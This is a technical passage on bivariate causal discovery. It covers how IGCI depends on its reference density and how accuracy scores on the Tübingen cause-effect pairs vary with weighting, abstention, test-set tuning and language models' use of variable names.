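The method can still work on noisy data. Janzing and colleagues tested it on water levels along the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones. With a uniform reference, it inferred the correct direction for 201 of 231 pairs of cities, including many distant pairs with a lot of noise. The pairs come from only 22 measuring stations, so they amount to far fewer than 231 independent tests.

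If f is a straight line, rescaling makes the two distributions identical and C is zero. If the slope of f is nearly constant, C is close to zero, and noise or a badly chosen reference density can decide its sign. A curve can look straight even though its slope varies enough to reveal the direction. Daniušis and colleagues got about 90 per cent of answers right for Y = X + 0.005·sin(40X), which looks like a straight line but has a slope that varies between 0.8 and 1.2.

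When the function cannot be inverted, the slope version gives the right answer with enough data. Neighbouring values of Y may come from different branches of the curve, with X values far apart, which makes Ĉ(Y→X) very large. But a small sample may miss one of the branches. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a V-shaped function with slopes of −2 and 2 and almost all of the data on the left arm. The estimates are then about log 2 for X → Y and −log 2 for Y → X, so the method chooses the wrong direction.

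The size of the score does not reliably indicate any of these problems. When Janzing and colleagues kept only the decisions with the largest scores on 70 Tübingen pairs, accuracy did not clearly improve, although it had in noise-free simulations.

### The choice of reference density

In the general form of IGCI, the inferred cause is the variable whose distribution is closer to its reference density. A uniform reference suits variables confined to a fixed range, and a Gaussian reference suits unbounded variables. Many real variables fit neither description, and Mooij and colleagues consider the choice of reference difficult and leave it open.

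Switching from the uniform to the Gaussian reference adds log(σ_X/σ_Y) to C, where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. The same two numbers are all that one popular variant uses. It estimates each entropy as if the variable were Gaussian, and with a uniform reference its score reduces to

C = log(σ_Y/σ_X).

So it compares standard deviation divided by range, and the variable with the smaller ratio becomes the effect. In the first example, the ratio is 0.298 for Y and 0.289 for X, which gives the wrong direction. These are the scores for both examples, where a negative score is correct:

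| Version | X uniform | X with density 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference, exact entropies | −0.307 | 0.360 |
| Gaussian reference, exact entropies | −0.339 | 0.058 |
| Uniform reference, entropies estimated as Gaussian | 0.032 | 0.302 |

This crude variant was nevertheless one of the best versions of IGCI on the Tübingen pairs in 2016. The theory behind IGCI can hardly explain this result, since two numbers per variable contain very little information about the shape of a function.

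The first author of the original IGCI paper has since compared the two reference densities on a wide range of test sets. Daniušis (2026), in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*, rescored decisions that other researchers had released for each pair. Some of the results were:

| Test set | Pairs | Correct, uniform reference | Correct, Gaussian reference |
|---|---|---|---|
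| AN (additive noise) | 100 | 20% | 100% |
| LS (noise whose spread depends on the cause) | 100 | 46% | 98% |
| MN-U (multiplicative uniform noise) | 100 | 11% | 100% |
| SIM (default simulation from the 2016 study) | 100 | 37% | 38% |
| SIM-G (the same, with nearly Gaussian causes) | 100 | 53% | 83% |
| Multi (linear and polynomial functions, several kinds of noise) | 300 | 92% | 68% |
| Tübingen pairs | 99 | 66% | 61% |

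The two versions differ only in how they rescale the data, but on AN one is always right and the other is wrong four times out of five. Neither version is better on every dataset.

The perfect scores probably have more to do with the simulations than with causation. Daniušis included a control that measures how closely each variable's values bunch together, without using the relationship between the two variables. It got 94 per cent of the AN pairs right, and across the 12 test sets other than the Tübingen pairs, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with that of Gaussian IGCI. If a simulation always draws causes from a similar distribution, a method can succeed by detecting that distribution. On the Tübingen pairs, the control was right only 26 per cent of the time.

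Someone with a single dataset can run both versions as an easy check. If they disagree, the answer depends on the choice of reference. Agreement is less informative, because both versions are wrong in the second example.

### Why the assumption might hold

Janzing and colleagues defended the assumption in 2012 with a model of how the function might arise. The model divides the range of X into short intervals and draws the log slope in each one at random, independently of the distribution of X. If the data and the reference density both spread over n intervals, the two sides of the assumption typically differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The difference shrinks as n grows because steep and flat stretches average out.

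The function x² does not fit this model, because its slope rises steadily from one end to the other. There is effectively one random choice instead of many, so nothing averages out. Janzing and colleagues give a similar counterexample with just two straight pieces. They offer no confidence level for IGCI, because any such level would depend on a model like this one, including a guess at the width of the intervals.

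*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives a second defence. Since the slope of f averages 1, f can be much steeper than that over only a small part of the interval, though it can be much flatter over most of it. If n values of X are picked uniformly at random, the probability that their log slopes add up to c or more is at most e^(−c). A large positive sum would therefore be surprising if X were the cause.

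The second Y = X² example shows how much the inference depends on assuming that X is distributed "evenly at random". With 100 data points, the log slopes add up to about 36, so the bound is e^(−36), less than one in a quadrillion, even though X is the cause. This tiny probability is good evidence that X is not uniform, but it is evidence against X → Y only if we already believe that a cause would be uniform.

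The same paper also reinterprets IGCI as counting functions. On a fine grid, the method selects the direction in which more increasing functions pass through the data, after adjusting for the total number of functions in each direction. IGCI then compares two likelihoods, but both models again draw the values of the cause uniformly. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* derives the rule from a causal form of the principle that alternatives are equally probable when there is no reason to favour one. All these derivations clarify what a user of IGCI has to assume, but they don't establish that a particular cause and mechanism are unrelated.

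Sometimes there is good reason to think that the distribution of the cause and the function are related. Janzing and colleagues name design and evolution as fundamental limits of the method, because both can move a cause towards the region where it has the most influence. Suppose an engineer builds a sensor that is most sensitive in the range where most measurements will fall, so that its readings are uniformly distributed even though the measured quantity is not. IGCI with a uniform reference would wrongly identify the readings as the cause of the quantity.

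## Scoring methods on the Tübingen pairs

Papers usually summarize a method's performance on the Tübingen pairs as one percentage. This percentage can vary widely for the same method, depending on how much weight each pair gets and whether the method must output a direction for every pair.

### Weights, accuracy and AUC

Many pairs share a source dataset. Seven come from the abalone data, each with age as the cause and a measure of size as the effect. The size measures are strongly correlated, so a method that gets one of these pairs right will probably get most of the others right. Mooij and colleagues therefore give the pairs from each dataset equal weights that add up to 1. Weighted accuracy is the total weight of the correctly decided pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs.

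Suppose a test consisted of the seven abalone pairs, with a weight of 1/7 each, and the sunspot pair, with a weight of 1. A method that is right on all the abalone pairs and wrong on the sunspot pair scores 87.5 per cent without weights and 50 per cent with them. The weights stop the abalone pairs from dominating the result, but they also give the doubtful sunspot label as much influence as the seven obvious abalone labels combined.

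In a forced decision, the method must choose a direction for every pair. In the 2016 study, a missing answer counted as wrong. A ranked evaluation also uses the method's confidence, such as the difference between its scores for the two directions. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the method favours "the first column causes the second" more strongly for a pair where this is true than for a pair where the reverse is true. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A method with modest accuracy can still have a high AUC if most of its mistakes are low-confidence decisions.

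Some recent papers also report the area under the decision rate curve (AUDRC). The evaluator sorts the decisions from most to least confident, computes the accuracy of the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these accuracies. With two right and two wrong decisions, the result is 0.79 if the right ones come first and 0.21 if they come last. Mooij and colleagues had used such curves in earlier work, but found it easy to overinterpret the beginning of a curve, where the accuracy is based on only a few decisions.

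### The 2016 study

Mooij and colleagues compared 37 variants of the ANM and IGCI methods on the 95 pairs in which each variable is a single number, and on four suites of simulated pairs, for which the causal direction is certain. Each suite had 100 pairs, with 1,000 samples per pair. The cause's distribution and the function were random, and the noise was an input to the function, like the cause, rather than a term added to its output. The default suite had no confounder. The second had a confounder that was typically about as influential as the cause, the third had little noise, and the fourth had nearly Gaussian causes and noise.

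They also made three small changes to the real data that should not affect a causal conclusion. The first rounded the more finely recorded variable until both variables had the same number of distinct values. The second did the reverse, spreading repeated values over the gap to the next value. The third added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹.

The original ANM method, which compares the p-values of HSIC tests, got 63 ± 10 per cent of the real pairs right, with an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. Across all the real, altered and simulated data, the ANM variants based on HSIC had accuracies between 63 and 85 per cent. Their accuracy was fairly stable, given that the simulations broke the model's assumptions with non-additive noise, measurement error and, in one suite, a confounder.

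Other ANM scores were less reliable. One entropy estimator had an accuracy of 69 ± 10 per cent on the real pairs and an AUC of 0.68 ± 0.06, not significantly different from the original method. Another, which ignores repeated values, did worse than chance. Scores that assume Gaussian variables did little better than chance on the real pairs but did well on the nearly Gaussian simulations.

IGCI's results depended heavily on the implementation. With a uniform reference density, no version did well on the simulated data, but most beat chance on the real pairs. With a Gaussian reference, accuracy ranged from below chance on the default suite to above 90 per cent on the nearly Gaussian one. The low-noise suite should have suited IGCI, but many of the suite's functions were non-invertible or nearly linear. With a uniform reference, adding tiny noise to the real pairs reduced the accuracy of both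 the original slope and original entropy versions to chance, and their AUC fell below chance.

Earlier reports had given these two versions an accuracy of around 80 per cent on the real pairs. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the drop came from using more pairs and more cautious weights. For the simulations, they point out that earlier studies had used much smoother distributions for the cause. They have no good explanation for why small changes to the data could reverse the accuracy of some versions. They also cannot say why some versions beat chance on the real pairs at all, which they call "somewhat of a mystery".

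### How high a score has to be

The 100 pairs come from 37 source datasets, so their total weight is 37. The study also happened to compare 37 methods. Because the best of 37 methods can look good by luck, Mooij and colleagues divided the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by 37. At that threshold, an accuracy of 65 per cent would be significant only with a total weight of about 120, more than three times what they had.

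If the 37 datasets were independent coin tosses, a single method chosen in advance would need 25 correct answers, or 68 per cent, to differ from chance at the 5 per cent level. The best of 37 methods would need 29, or 78 per cent. The original ANM method's 63 per cent is below both thresholds. Its margin of ± 10 points looks more like a 68 per cent interval than a 95 per cent one, which would be about ± 16 points for 37 tosses.

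Mooij and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was too small to establish that any of the methods works on real data. They thought collecting more pairs was more urgent than developing more methods. In the ten years since, researchers have developed many more methods but have added only eight pairs to the benchmark.

### Abstention and selection

Published scores are hard to compare because each method's developers chose their own pairs and settings. Wietse Stienstra tried to remove these differences in *One Ruler*, published in June 2026. Stienstra re-evaluated the methods on 102 pairs (100 for SLOPE), required a decision on every pair and allowed no tuning on the benchmark.

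| Method | How it chooses a direction | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Fits curves both ways and picks the direction that describes the data in fewer bits | 77.2% |
| File compressor | Picks the direction in which the sorted data compress better | 74.7% |
| RECI | Fits a simple curve both ways and picks the direction with the smaller squared error | 70.7% |
| IGCI, uniform reference | Compares entropies or slopes | 66.1% |
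| IGCI, Gaussian reference | The same | 54.5% |

SLOPE's published score was 82.4 per cent. The difference from 77.2 per cent is mostly due to abstention, because SLOPE runs a significance test and gives no answer if the result is unclear. When Stienstra took the developers' stored output and left out the two pairs on which SLOPE had abstained, the score was 81.7 per cent. Two pairs out of 100 can matter this much because pairs are weighted. If each of the two had the full weight of 1 in a total of about 37, removing them would raise 77.2 per cent to 77.2 × 37/35 = 81.6 per cent.

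It is often sensible for a method to abstain on some pairs, but its accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of pairs it answered. The file compressor, for example, scores 74.7 per cent on all pairs and 88.4 per cent on the half it is most confident about.

Scores also rise when developers use the test pairs to choose a model. RECI's developers tried several ways of splitting the data, selected the model that did best on the test data and reported the result for the best type of curve. Stienstra found that RECI gets only about 63 to 65 per cent if the type of curve is fixed in advance. This problem also affects the 70.7 per cent in the table, because it comes from the type of curve that RECI's developers had found to work best on real data.

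The compression method has no fitted parameters. It rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts the Y values by X, and compresses the differences between neighbours with bz2, an ordinary file compressor. If Y is a smooth function of X with some noise, neighbouring Y values are close and the differences compress well. It then repeats this with the roles swapped, and adjusts both results for how well each variable compresses in its original order.

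On the 100 pairs used for SLOPE, the compressor, which takes only a few lines of code, scored 76.0 per cent. The two methods disagreed on 34 of these pairs. SLOPE was right on 20 and the compressor on 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The compressor's own margin above chance is less certain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 63.2 to 84.7 per cent. The paper also gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which matches 76 heads in 102 independent coin tosses. But the compressor got only 68 of the 102 pairs right, for which the same calculation gives about 0.0005. That calculation also assumes the pairs are independent, and pairs from one source are not.

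Part of the compressor's success comes from the shape of each variable's distribution, as with IGCI, rather than from what it was designed to measure. On invertible functions without noise, it should favour neither direction and so be right half the time. In Stienstra's test it was right 27.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from never for a cubic function to 78 per cent for an S-shaped one. On the real pairs, replacing the values by their ranks lowered its score by 16 points.

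### Different scores for the same method

Some newer methods are neural networks that learn from simulated datasets with known causes. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, present one that takes a dataset and outputs a causal graph directly. It got 78 of 102 Tübingen pairs right, or 76.5 per cent, the highest unweighted score in their comparison. Its weighted accuracy was lower, at 68.4 per cent, because the pairs it got wrong had larger weights on average. Two older methods designed for pairs, SLOPPY (a relative of SLOPE) and HECI, both scored 60.3 per cent without weights, but 69.8 and 68.9 per cent with them.

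Several other papers from 2026 ran or rescored some of the same methods. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) tested 17 existing methods alongside their own. Daniušis used 99 pairs, as did Klippert, Huynh and Marx in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*. Their method, LOSCAR, tests location-scale noise models with the help of a pretrained network. The table shows weighted accuracies in per cent. Two numbers in a cell are for two versions of the method.

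| Method | Stienstra | Blöbaum and colleagues | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Daniušis | Klippert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 77.2 | – | 73.3 | – | – |
| RECI | 70.7 | 63.7 | 70.5 | 73.6 / 65.6 | – |
| IGCI | 66.1 / 54.5 | – | 60.9 | 68.0 / 56.3 | – |
| QCCD (quantile regression) | – | – | 69.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| ROCHE (location-scale noise) | – | – | 53.0 | – | 77.3 |
| FoundCause | – | 68.4 | – | – | 61.0 |
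| CDFM (pretrained network) | – | 57.4 | – | – | 62.3 |

Some of the differences have a known cause. Daniušis's higher RECI score comes from a cubic without linear or quadratic terms, and the lower one from full polynomials. The higher IGCI score comes from the uniform reference and the lower one from the Gaussian, as in Stienstra's test. *CDFM* (2026) used 95 pairs and concluded that its model works across diverse real-world domains, which is hard to reconcile with the two weighted scores here.

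The 24-point gap for ROCHE is harder to explain. Brogueira and Figueiredo's copy of the program evidently works, since it got every pair right in several simulated suites. Their ANM result is more suspect. Their ANM program scored 60.4 per cent on the real pairs, close to the 2016 figure, but only 51 per cent on the simulated AN suite, where the noise is additive. Another ANM program, in Daniušis's comparison, got all 100 of those pairs right. If a program performs no better than chance when its assumptions hold, its score on real data reveals little about the method, so it is worth testing a program on such simulated pairs before trusting its score.

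The highest weighted accuracy in these comparisons is 81.6 per cent, which Daniušis reports for GRCI, another method based on location-scale noise. Brogueira and Figueiredo say that GRCI requires training on the benchmark, so they advise caution about its results. They left out another method, GPLVM, for the same reason. However, Daniušis's description of GRCI mentions no such training.

Even with the same 99 pairs for every method, the ranking is uncertain. Daniušis gives these 95 per cent intervals for the weighted scores:

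| Method | Weighted accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GRCI | 81.6% | 70–90% |
| QCCD | 77.1% | 65–86% |
| RECI, cubic | 73.6% | 61–83% |
| IGCI, uniform reference | 68.0% | 55–79% |
| RECI, polynomial | 65.6% | 53–77% |
| IGCI, Gaussian reference | 56.3% | 43–68% |

The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 60 independent pairs. If pairs from the same source tend to succeed or fail together, the intervals should be even wider.

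Simulated data can reveal much smaller differences between methods, but accuracy on it poorly predicts accuracy on the real pairs. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's tests, the LCUBE method got every pair right in five simulated suites but only 58.9 per cent of the real ones. SLOPE had the highest accuracy on the real pairs but got only 18 per cent right on the simulated suite AN and 7 per cent on a suite with multiplicative noise. LOSCAR averages 90.0 per cent over 19 benchmarks and gets 71.7 per cent on the Tübingen pairs.

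Brogueira and Figueiredo note that the causes in the real pairs tend to have fewer distinct values than the effects, as when researchers record age in whole years. A method that always chose the variable with fewer distinct values as the cause would therefore beat chance without detecting anything causal. Brogueira and Figueiredo checked their own method, RDMDL, on pairs in which each variable has at least a third as many distinct values as there are rows. Its AUC was 0.845 on these pairs and 0.82 on all pairs, so it doesn't seem to rely on this difference. But the filtered pairs carry only 39 per cent of the total weight in an already small benchmark.

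### Language models

A large language model can identify the cause in many of these pairs without seeing any data. Given the names "altitude" and "temperature", it can draw on its training text. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed existing algorithms on pairwise causal discovery. *Deep Causal Learning*, a 2022 survey that has since been updated, explains that the models used the names and descriptions of the variables, whereas earlier algorithms used the data values.

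In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) use altitude and temperature to illustrate the difference between inferring a causal direction from measurements and reading in Wikipedia that air gets colder with height. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text already contains the relevant causal facts. This would also explain some of the models' mistakes, since text contains false causal claims too.

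A language model may even have memorized the Tübingen pairs, which have been public for years, along with their descriptions and directions. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether language models can reconstruct widely used causal graphs, which are larger than the Tübingen pairs. Based on the results, it questions those benchmarks and calls for new ones that models cannot have seen.

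Even if a language model has not memorized the pairs, its score may not reflect any use of the data. Most of the labels come from people who considered what the variables mean, and a language model given the names does much the same, so a high score shows that it agrees with those people. Replacing all the measurements with random numbers would not change the score of a model that answers from the names alone, but it would reduce the score of a method that uses the data to chance.
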